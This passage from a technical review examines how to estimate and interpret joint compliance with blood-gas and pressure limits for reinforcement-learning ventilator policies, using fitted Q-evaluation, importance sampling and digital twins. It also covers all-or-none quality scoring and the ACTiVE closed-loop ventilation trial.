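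A large effective sample size doesn't prove that a policy resembles clinical practice. Volkers trained one policy to even out the patients' weights. For one patient, the clinicians had a 71% probability of making the first recorded choice and the policy had 4%. At most later steps, the policy was nearly twice as likely as the clinicians to make the recorded choice, so the patient's weight, which is the product of these probability ratios, was an unremarkable 3.3. Policies trained this way had a much smaller effective sample size on new patients.

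### Fitted Q-evaluation with a joint indicator

FQE doesn't need the clinicians' probabilities. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset for insulin treatment in intensive care, uses it partly because those probabilities are unknown and complex. To estimate joint compliance with FQE, a researcher would:

1. Take each recorded step, with its state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, and set $c=1$ if all limits held afterwards and $c=0$ if any failed.
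2. Find the action $\pi(s')$ that the policy would choose in the next state.
3. Calculate the target $y=c+Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$, where $Q_{k-1}$ is the previous round's estimate and is zero once the episode has ended.
4. Fit a new model $Q_k$ to the targets, and repeat until the estimates settle.
5. Average $Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the patients' first states.

For episodes of 36 steps, the average is the expected number of compliant steps, and dividing it by 36 gives the step rate. The state must include the time left in the episode. The target leaves out the usual discount, which would make early compliance count for more than later compliance. Kondrup and colleagues trained DeepVent with a discount of 0.75 per four-hour step, so a reward one day later counted for 18% as much.

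The violation-free rate needs a product instead of a sum:

$$y=c\,Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$$

with $Q$ equal to 1 after the last step. One violation makes the whole product zero, so $Q$ estimates the probability of finishing the episode without any.

FQE's weakness is that its model produces an estimate for any setting, including settings that clinicians never used in similar patients. It has no effective sample size that would reveal when this happens. Yousuf and colleagues found that even a small change to the actions could make FQE badly wrong. They replaced exact ventilator settings with ranges, then converted the ranges back to exact settings in four ways. FQE greatly overestimated the results or failed to converge with three of the four.

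The conversion also affects compliance. IntelliLung's ranges include a PEEP of 8 to 12 cmH2O and a driving pressure of 22 to 26 cmH2O. Together they allow a PIP from 30 to 38 cmH2O, so the same recommendation could stay within or exceed a limit of 35 cmH2O.

Frost and colleagues checked FQE against known results in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. Its estimates were fairly accurate when the training data kept the original timing of decisions. When they averaged the data into two-hour or four-hour windows, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Averaging can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. In real intensive-care records, this happened in more than 70% of cases where a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same window. Ventilator records could have the same problem. If a clinician raises the pressure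 because carbon dioxide is high, averaging over two hours may make the higher pressure look like the cause of the high carbon dioxide.

Doubly robust methods start from FQE's prediction and use importance weights to correct it with recorded outcomes. They still need enough patients who received treatment similar to what the policy would choose.

### Why estimates for separate limits don't combine

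Both methods can also estimate the rate for each limit separately. In the example with five patients, importance sampling gives 75% for oxygen and 50% for carbon dioxide. With those rates, the joint rate could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. Multiplying them gives 37.5%, but the estimate from the joint indicator is 25%. Separate FQE models each have their own errors, so their estimates may also be inconsistent. For example, the estimated joint rate may be higher than the estimated rate for one of the limits.

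Simulation studies have also reported separate rates, even though they could have counted the joint rate directly. In *Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics*, Ward, Asmar and colleagues (2024) compared several controllers with the ARDSnet protocol, a set of clinical rules for ventilation, on 100 simulated patients with ARDS over 48 hours. They listed how often each of nine measurements was in range. Under ARDSnet, the averages ran from 82% for heart rate to 100% for plateau pressure. The nine miss rates add up to 58 percentage points, so all nine measurements could have been in range together between 42% and 82% of the time. For a controller that simulated 32 possible treatment sequences before each decision, the range is 32% to 83%. The reported figures therefore don't show which of the two kept all nine measurements in range more often.

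### Similar settings in different patients

Developers often check a policy by comparing its settings with those clinicians chose. Kondrup and colleagues did this for DeepVent in an early study. DeepVent mostly chose a PEEP of 0 to 5 cmH2O and a tidal volume below 7.5 ml/kg, and they concluded that its recommendations were safe. The comparison also exposed a serious problem with DDQN, which often chose tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg.

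A policy can pass this check and still treat every patient wrongly. If clinicians gave a PEEP of 5 to patients with mild disease and 15 to an equal number with severe disease, and the policy did the reverse, the two charts of PEEP would be identical. Separate charts for each setting also don't show which settings the policy combines, so they can't show how often PEEP and driving pressure together exceed the limit on PIP.

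Yousuf and colleagues therefore measured how well the policy's choices fit the recorded pairs of states and actions. They trained a neural network on those pairs to estimate how likely each one is, and then calculated

$$d^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\log p(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

which is the average log-likelihood of each recorded state paired with the policy's choice. A higher value means that the choices are more like those clinicians made in similar patients. For tidal volume, the overall distributions looked much like the clinicians', but the measure was −11.77 for a version of IntelliLung trained with an algorithm called IQL and −167.77 for a version trained with one called EDAC.

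Across all settings, the versions with higher FQE values fitted the records less well.

| Policy | FQE value | Fit to recorded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | none |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

EDAC may have found better treatments that clinicians rarely use, or FQE may have overestimated the value of treatments with little data behind them. We can't tell which from the table, but the second possibility is a good reason to distrust the highest value.

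Because the measure is an average of logarithms, a few very unusual choices can dominate it, and no particular value shows that a policy is safe. A good fit is also little evidence of compliance, because a policy that copied the clinicians exactly would fit the records well and violate the clinical limits as often as they do.

### What a simulated patient adds

A simulator calculates how a patient would have responded to a setting they never received. The model behind Yu and colleagues' digital twins solves the equations for each part of the body in turn, then feeds the last results into the first equations of the next round. Its output includes PaO2, PaCO2 and airway pressure for the same patient at the same moment, so a researcher can directly count how often all the limits are met at once.

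Some researchers instead learn a simulator from hospital records. This also lets them count directly how often all limits are met at once, but the count is reliable only if the simulator reproduces how measurements vary together. If it adds independent random errors to oxygen and carbon dioxide, it may lose part of the real dependence between them, which would move the estimated joint rate towards the product of the rates for each limit.

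#### Checking the predictions

Researchers usually validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements from real patients. Yu and colleagues cite earlier validation studies of their simulator but report no prediction errors for the 98 twins. Ward and colleagues used a different simulator, the Pulse Physiology Engine, and say its predictions matched measurements best for moderate ARDS. That leaves more doubt about the most severe cases, in which patients are most likely to fall outside a limit. The diabetes simulator that Frost and colleagues used has a stronger record, as the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it as a substitute for animal studies before human trials.

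*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) asks researchers to validate simulators along the paths that the new policy would produce. For a ventilator, a researcher could fit a digital twin to data from a patient's first day, then check how well it predicts blood gases after a clinician makes a large change to the settings. Accuracy under a clinician's usual settings is weaker evidence if the policy would choose very different ones.

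#### Errors near a limit

The same prediction error matters more for a patient close to a threshold. Suppose errors in PaCO2 are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. With a limit of 60 mmHg, the simulator would wrongly place a patient whose true value is 50 over the limit about 2% of the time, and a patient at 58 about 34% of the time. A simulator with a small average error can therefore misclassify many patients if the policy keeps them just inside the limits. A validation study should report errors near each threshold as well as overall.

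Estimating joint compliance with a simulator also requires several outputs to be right at once. Suppose a simulator correctly classifies whether a patient meets each of three limits 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will pass a compliant patient only 86% of the time, because an error on any limit makes the patient appear non-compliant. It will pass a patient who misses one limit 4.5% of the time. If 60% of patients meet all three limits and the rest miss one each, the simulated joint rate would be about 53%.

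Errors in different outputs are often linked, because one wrong property of the lung affects several outputs. The earlier idealised patient with very stiff lungs reached a PaCO2 of 58 mmHg at a PEEP of 10. That calculation assumed the lungs expand by 15 mL per cmH2O. If the true figure were 14, only 7% lower, the tidal volume would fall from 375 to 350 mL and PaCO2 would rise to about 72 mmHg. A policy that corrected this by raising the pressure could then break the PIP limit, moving the failure from one limit to another. Separate accuracy figures for each output would not show this, so researchers should also compare predicted and observed failure patterns.

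### When the records and the twins disagree

In the test by Yu and colleagues, DeepVent had a high FQE score but low compliance. FQE may have estimated the reward incorrectly, or the reward may never have measured compliance. The first explanation is plausible because their records used two-hour windows, which made FQE overestimate the reward in the diabetes simulator.

Results from Ward and colleagues support the second. They measured both reward and time in range inside one simulator, with no off-policy method. Even so, the controller that simulated 32 sequences earned slightly more reward than ARDSnet but kept tidal volume and blood pH in range slightly less often. They suggest that the reward did not match the health goals.

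In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the records and the estimation method the same. Their reward combined short-term gas exchange with final outcomes such as survival. Of 138,240 ventilation policies, 17,182 performed well at first, but 44% of those proved suboptimal when the two parts of the reward were weighted differently.

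Putting the limits into the reward would not remove every bias. In Rhee's stroke study, FQE showed an advantage of 0.0101 over physicians (P = 0.0002). But part of the reward reflected how sick patients were before treatment, and when Rhee subtracted the part predicted by their initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (P = 0.291). A joint indicator could have the same problem, since sicker patients miss more limits and receive more aggressive ventilation. If the recorded state doesn't fully describe the illness, FQE's estimate of the effect of the settings could include the effect of the illness.

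Two analyses could help separate the explanations. Yu and colleagues could repeat FQE on the Boston records with the joint indicator as the reward. If DeepVent then ranked below the clinicians, the original choice of reward would probably explain the disagreement. They could also let the clinicians' policy treat the twins, with enough variation in its choices, and save the results in the same form as hospital records. They could then apply FQE to these simulated records and compare its estimate for DeepVent with DeepVent's counted rate in the same twins. Any gap beyond chance would come from FQE or the processing of the records. If FQE passed both checks but the Boston estimates still differed from the rates in the twins, the likely causes would be simulator error, differences between the patients, or sampling error from having only 98 twins.

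Until someone does this, the missing limits are the simpler explanation.

### Evidence from patients

Zhao arranges evidence for treatment policies on a ladder with six rungs. The right-hand column below applies each one to joint compliance.

| Rung | Question about joint compliance |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the limits and time steps suit these patients? |
| Identification | Have clinicians used the policy's settings in similar patients? |
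| Estimation | What joint rate do different methods give, and how uncertain is it? |
| Stress testing | Does the rate hold for sicker patients, other thresholds and plausible simulator errors? |
| Prospective study | How often do patients stay within all limits when staff use the policy? |
| Lifecycle | Does the rate last as patients and hospital practice change? |

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) and importance sampling can be used to estimate joint compliance from hospital records. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate where possible, along with the effective sample size, the distance between the policy and clinical practice, and the share of decisions with too little data behind them. If the estimates disagree, researchers should report the disagreement as a result rather than select the most favourable estimate. Digital twins can provide another estimate and are well suited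 to stress tests, but neither they nor the records show what happens when staff use the policy at the bedside.

A common first step towards that is a silent trial, in which the policy makes recommendations from live data but staff don't see them. This can show how often measurements are missing and how often the recommended settings would break the PIP limit. It can't directly measure compliance with the blood-gas limits, because patients don't receive the recommended settings.

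Researchers can count the joint rate without estimating unseen responses only in a study where patients receive the settings. Yousuf and colleagues planned a prospective study of IntelliLung in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland. In such studies, clinicians may accept, change or ignore each recommendation, so the joint rate reflects both the policy and the clinicians' decisions. Recording every override and the settings the policy had recommended would help researchers identify which breaches occurred when clinicians followed its advice.

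## Whether a higher joint rate means better care

Even an exact count of joint compliance in real patients shows only how often their measurements stayed within all the limits, not whether the patients did better. Researchers have debated a similar score for hospitals and physicians since 2006, and a trial of 1,201 ventilated patients has tested whether automated ventilation improves recovery in addition to measurements.

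### The case for all-or-none scoring

In a 2006 commentary, Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick proposed counting the share of patients who receive every element of recommended care. Patients who receive only some of the elements count as failures.

Their argument starts from the patient's need for all of the elements. CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare programme, considers all-or-none scoring especially useful when completing only part of a set of tasks brings no benefit. Ventilation only partly fits this description. Good oxygenation doesn't undo the damage from excessive pressure, but keeping within two of three limits is usually better than keeping within none.

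The next premise is that partial credit hides failures. If a hospital delivers each of six elements of care to 90% of its patients, its average score is 90%, but as few as 40% of the patients may have received all six. *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance* (Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, 2015) quotes Nolan and Berwick's view that health care "should not be satisfied with partial credit or incomplete execution".

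Finally, Nolan and Berwick argued that a strict score makes faults in the system easier to see. When some clinicians complained that they were already trying as hard as they could, Nolan and Berwick replied in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006) that trying harder was not the solution, and that organisations should provide support that makes reliable care easier. For a ventilator policy, the system includes the sensors, the settings the policy may choose and the staff who respond to its advice.

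The comparison with hospital care is imperfect because some ventilated patients can't meet every limit under any setting, whereas nearly every patient eligible for a prescribed drug can receive it. Part of a low joint rate may therefore not be a fault in care. CMS counts only the elements for which a patient was eligible, and comparing the joint rate with the attainable rate makes a similar allowance.

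### Objections and replies

#### One miss counts like five

The critic Van Matre described three patients with diabetes who each needed five elements of care. Patient A received all five, patient B almost all and patient C none, yet an all-or-none measure gives B and C the same score. Nolan and Berwick accepted this, but they had designed their example to separate A from B, and said that comparing B with C would require a measure with different elements.

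The objection matters most when complete success is rare. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) scored 2,822 physicians on ten measures of diabetes care, using 63,869 patient charts. The average physician met all ten measures in 10% of patients, while the average weighted score, which gave partial credit, was 71%. For 982 physicians (35%), no patient met all ten, so their all-or-none score was zero. Their weighted scores ranged from the bottom tenth of all physicians to the top tenth, and 132 of these physicians were in the top half.

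Chance probably produced some of the zeros. A physician whose true rate is 10% has a 35% chance of scoring zero on ten charts. The two scores agreed much better about the best physicians. Of the 282 in the top tenth on the all-or-none score, 263 were in the top fifth on the weighted one. A joint rate is therefore more useful for comparing good ventilator policies than for comparing poor ones. In the BRAVE study, the median joint rate under conventional ventilation was only 2.7%, so it would be hard to distinguish a mediocre treatment from a terrible one.

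#### One bad measurement spoils the score

CMS warns that an unreliable component makes an all-or-none score less reliable. Weng and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.78 for the all-or-none score and 0.91 for the weighted score. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation between physicians that reflects real differences rather than which patients happened to be selected. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the all-or-none score would need about 2.9 times as many patients to be as reliable as the weighted score, or roughly 65 per physician instead of 23.

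In the SAVE-O2 AI trial, the measured benefit of automatic oxygen adjustment depended on which sensor measured it. According to Critical Care Reviews, the trial compared automatic with manual adjustment in 300 US hospital patients who were not on ventilators. Each patient wore two oxygen sensors. Automation increased the time in the target range by 28 percentage points according to the sensor that controlled the device, but by only 14 according to the hospital's own sensor. A 14-point discrepancy in one of four measurements would change their average by 3.5 points, but it could change a joint score by the full 14 if the other three measurements were always in range.

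CMS's remedy is to make sure that every component is well designed. Defenders of the joint rate can also point out that a repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing, as IntelliLung's range reward showed.

#### A near miss counts like a disaster

Another critic, Chelmowski, noted that a foot examination one week overdue counts the same as one several years overdue. Nolan and Berwick replied that turning a continuous measurement into a yes or no always loses this information, however the answers are combined. They thought all-or-none scoring best suited steps in care that are naturally yes-or-no, such as giving a patient a needed drug.

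That is a fair defence of the method, but it weakens the case for using the method on ventilation. PaO2, PaCO2 and PIP are all continuous, and the two blood gases are results of care rather than steps in it.

#### Unequal harms weigh the same

*The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) criticises a score for bowel cancer surgery that counts a patient as a failure after any bad outcome, so an extended hospital stay counts as much as a death. It suggests ranking the outcomes by harm or by patients' preferences. Shwartz and colleagues describe two simpler changes. One is to restrict the list to a core set of elements with the best evidence, and the other is to count patients as successes if they receive most of the elements. The second would let a ventilator policy pass even if it broke the same limit, dangerously, in every patient, so the core set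 seems better here.

Weighted scores have the same problem, because somebody has to choose the weights. Barclay and colleagues warn that different weights might allow almost any ranking of hospitals. One US safety score originally gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery, because it weighted incidents by how common they were.

#### When the choice of score changes the ranking

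For some data, the two kinds of score rank hospitals nearly the same way. *Comparison of composite measure methodologies for rewarding quality of care*, by Eapen and colleagues, examined 194,245 heart attack patients at 334 hospitals. One score was the share of opportunities for correct care that the hospital took, and the other was all-or-none. The median hospital scored 95.5% on the first and 88.9% on the second, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.93.

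Shwartz and colleagues also describe a British comparison of 60 family practices, in which the all-or-none ranking correlated at only about 0.80 with the rankings from other methods, while many of those other rankings correlated with each other above 0.90.

In the formula for the joint rate, $M$ is the average number of limits missed per failing patient. If every hospital has the same $M$ and the same list of elements applies to every patient, the joint rate and the average score both depend only on the total of the miss rates, so they should rank hospitals the same way. Ventilator policies can differ in $M$, because one may miss several limits in each of a few patients while another meets one limit at the expense of another in many patients. Agreement between the hospital rankings is therefore weak evidence that an average score would rank ventilator policies correctly.

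### Scores that keep the size of a breach

#### Duration and depth

The closed-loop ventilation studies make the score less all-or-none by adding an acceptable zone between optimal and critical. Another option is to record how long each breach lasts and how far it exceeds the limit. Multiplying the two loses information, because four hours at a PaCO2 of 66 mmHg and one hour at 84 mmHg both give 24 mmHg-hours above a limit of 60. Reporting the time spent beyond each of several thresholds distinguishes the two cases.

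Critical Care Reviews gives such figures for SAVE-O2 AI. The last row is part of the row above it.

| Oxygen saturation | Automatic (% of time) | Manual (% of time) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 96% | 9.2 | 29.1 |
| 90% to 96% (target) | 85 | 63 |
| 88% to 89% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Below 88% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Below 85% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Most of the gain in target time came from less time with excess oxygen. Time with oxygen saturation below 85% fell by about half, but only by 0.9 percentage points, or 13 minutes a day. Someone who saw only that target time rose from 63% to 85% might have expected a much larger reduction in dangerously low oxygen.

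For ventilation, Su and colleagues plan to report the share of time within range and the share above a set threshold for each of REALVENT's four limits, alongside the joint rate.

#### The smallest normalised margin

A single number can also show how far a patient is from breaking, or from meeting, the full set of limits. For each limit $L_j$, take the distance between the measurement $x_j$ and the limit, and divide it by a scale $s_j$ so that different units become comparable:

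$$g_j=\frac{L_j-x_j}{s_j}\ \text{(upper limit)},\qquad g_j=\frac{x_j-L_j}{s_j}\ \text{(lower limit)},\qquad G=\min_j g_j$$

The smallest normalised margin $G$ is zero or more only when the patient meets every limit, so the share of patients with $G\ge0$ is the joint compliance rate.

A natural choice for $s_j$ is the distance from the limit to a value that clinicians would call critical. Suppose they choose a PaO2 of 50 mmHg, a PaCO2 of 75 mmHg and a PIP of 40 cmH2O. With the limits of 60, 60 and 35 from the test in the digital twins, the scales are 10, 15 and 5. For a patient with a PaO2 of 72, a PaCO2 of 63 and a PIP of 28, the margins are

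$$\frac{72-60}{10}=1.2,\qquad\frac{60-63}{15}=-0.2,\qquad\frac{35-28}{5}=1.4$$

so $G=-0.2$. The patient misses the carbon dioxide limit by a fifth of the distance to the critical value. The table compares this patient, A, with two others.

| Patient | PaO2 | PaCO2 | PIP | All limits met | Average margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 63 | 28 | no | 0.80 | −0.2 |
| B | 72 | 90 | 28 | no | 0.20 | −2.0 |
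| C | 61 | 57 | 34 | yes | 0.17 | 0.1 |

The joint score can't distinguish A from B. The average margin ranks B above C because B's good oxygen and pressure offset its PaCO2 of 90 mmHg. The smallest margin ranks C first, A second and B last, and it also shows that C is only narrowly within the limits.

With these scales, $G$ also reproduces the three zones. A patient is optimal when $G$ is at least 0, critical when it is below −1 and acceptable in between.

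The scales don't affect whether $G$ is negative, but they affect which failure looks worse. A fourth patient whose only miss is a PaO2 of 56 has $G=-0.4$, worse than A. If clinicians set the critical PaCO2 at 65 instead of 75, A's margin would become −0.6 and A would rank as worse. Because $G$ is the smallest margin, it also ignores how many limits a patient misses, so a patient who misses all three by a fifth of the critical distance scores the same as A. Averaging $G$ over patients would let a very safe patient's score offset B's, so it is better to report the shares of patients with $G$ below 0 and below −1.

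### The ACTiVE trial

None of these refinements shows whether staying within the limits helps patients. The largest test of automated ventilation so far is the ACTiVE trial, which Sinnige and colleagues (2026) report in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of the start of ventilation. The analysis included 602 patients on INTELLiVENT-ASV and 599 on conventional ventilation with a protocol. The main outcome was the number of ventilator-free days at day 28, counted as zero for patients who died.

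Automation did not significantly increase ventilator-free days. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 days without it (odds ratio 0.91, 95% CI 0.77 to 1.06; P = 0.23). The table adds secondary results from The Bottom Line.

| Outcome | Closed-loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days, median | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days of ventilation in survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
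| Severe low oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning patients onto their fronts | 14.4% | 20.3% |
| Ventilation in the critical zone | 26.9% | 45.0% |

The differences in severe low oxygen and rescue treatment were not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. The median patient spent at least 96% of ventilated hours in the assigned mode, so poor adherence can't explain the result.

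The records differ on whether quality of breathing, the share of breaths or time within set zones, was a co-primary or secondary endpoint. The Dutch register entry, Onderzoek met Mensen's *Effect of Automated Closed-loop Ventilation versus Conventional Ventilation on Duration and Quality* (2020), lists it as co-primary. The copy of the US registration on trials.co, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation Versus Conventional Ventilation on Duration and Quality*, lists it as secondary, as do the final report and the protocol by Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022), *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*.

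Quality was higher with automation, with 1.5 times the odds of being in a better zone (95% CI 1.43 to 1.57) among the roughly 156 patients with enough data. The protocol limited this analysis to 24 hours early in ventilation and to centres that could record every breath. The interval looks too narrow for 156 people. If each patient counted once, it would be more than ten times as wide on the log scale, so the analysis probably treated breaths or moments as separate observations, as one of the analyses in BRAVE did.

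The confidence interval for the difference in critical ventilation is more believable. The Bottom Line reports a difference of 24.6 percentage points (95% CI 12.6 to 36.6), although subtracting the two percentages in the table gives 18.1. An adjusted model might explain the mismatch. Either figure suggests a real improvement in the patients with recordings.

### Why patients did not leave the ventilator sooner

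One possible explanation is that the limits are poor surrogates. A surrogate is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. To justify using one, a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough, because sicker patients both miss more limits and die more often.

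Several results suggest that meeting clinical targets is only weakly linked to better outcomes. In the heart attack data, both hospital scores had a correlation of about −0.25 with mortality, so each explained only about 6% of its variation between hospitals. SAVE-O2 AI found no benefit in respiratory failure, length of stay or survival, but with nine deaths among 300 patients, it was unlikely to detect one. *New findings on intraoperative ventilation* (Stanton, 2025) describes a trial in open abdominal surgery in which anaesthetists used driving pressure to guide a high PEEP. Patients had no fewer lung complications than with a standard low PEEP, although observational studies link low driving pressure with survival.

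Some evidence supports counting the elements of care together. CMS cites a 2010 study by Stulberg and colleagues in which surgical patients had fewer infections when an all-or-none score for preventive care was higher, although no single measure was significantly linked to infection. But the study was observational, and its elements were steps in care rather than blood gases.

Another explanation is that the gain was too small to affect the main outcome. If the critical-zone percentages describe time, automation reduced critical ventilation by roughly four to six hours on the first day. Only about a third of the patients were on a ventilator because of respiratory failure. About half had suffered a cardiac arrest or had a neurological problem, and their recovery may depend more on the brain than on the lungs. Botta and colleagues planned for 1,200 patients in order to detect an average gain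 of 1.5 ventilator-free days. If only the patients with respiratory failure could benefit, they would have had to gain an average of nearly five days to produce that difference. Detecting an overall gain of half a day would take nine times as many patients, or about 10,800.

The conventional care may also have been good enough to leave little room for improvement. Staff in that group aimed for tidal volumes of 6 to 8 ml/kg and plateau pressures of at most 30 cmH2O, and they checked at least three times a day whether patients could move to lighter support. In a meta-analysis of 62 trials summarised by NEJM Clinician, automated weaning shortened ventilation by 1.7 days compared with usual care. NEJM Clinician's comment on ACTiVE notes that most studies in an earlier meta-analysis were small or took place in units with variable practice.

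Good care in the comparison group is a more convincing explanation for weaning than for the limits. If 45% of conventional ventilation was in the critical zone, the protocol clearly left room for improvement on the limits. But staff in both groups followed a protocol for taking patients off the ventilator, which removed much of the advantage that automation may have had in earlier trials. Ventilator-free days depend heavily on when patients come off the ventilator, so they could stay the same even if gentler ventilation reduced lung injury in some patients.

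ACTiVE is therefore evidence against a large benefit from this improvement in this mix of patients, but it doesn't show that the limits are useless. REALVENT may give a more direct answer, because all its patients have ARDS and Su and colleagues will measure markers of inflammation in the blood as well as joint compliance. It is too small to settle the effect on recovery, because under ACTiVE's assumptions a trial of 208 patients could reliably detect only differences of about 3.6 ventilator-free days or more.

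### What ACTiVE implies for learned policies

The INTELLiVENT-ASV trial is relevant to learned policies, although the system it tested isn't one, because the lungs respond to pressure and volume in the same way whether a rule or a neural network chose them. A developer whose policy achieves a similar gain in compliance, in similar patients, has no good reason to promise earlier recovery. T-CQL's lead of four percentage points over the clinicians' policy in the digital twins is an even weaker basis for that promise.

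A learned policy could also harm patients in ways that the rules of a closed-loop ventilator prevent. It might meet the listed limits with unusual combinations of settings, or have the same joint rate as the ventilator but break the limits by a wider margin. In ACTiVE, clinicians could override the automated settings at any time, so the trial's safety record reflects both the ventilator and the staff.

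Training a policy on the limits makes its joint rate even weaker evidence of better care. The device in SAVE-O2 AI aimed for a saturation of 92% to 94% and was scored on the wider range of 90% to 96%, so a high share of time in range partly reflected its design. A policy with the limits in its reward has the same advantage over clinicians, who also weigh comfort, sedation and the patient's chances of breathing unaided.

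On the other hand, a policy that learns from survival or ventilator-free days might improve those outcomes without raising the joint rate, perhaps by recognising earlier who can come off the ventilator. ACTiVE doesn't rule this out. It also didn't test what happens when compliance falls far below that of protocolised care, so its result doesn't show that a policy that breaks the limits much more often than clinicians do would be safe.
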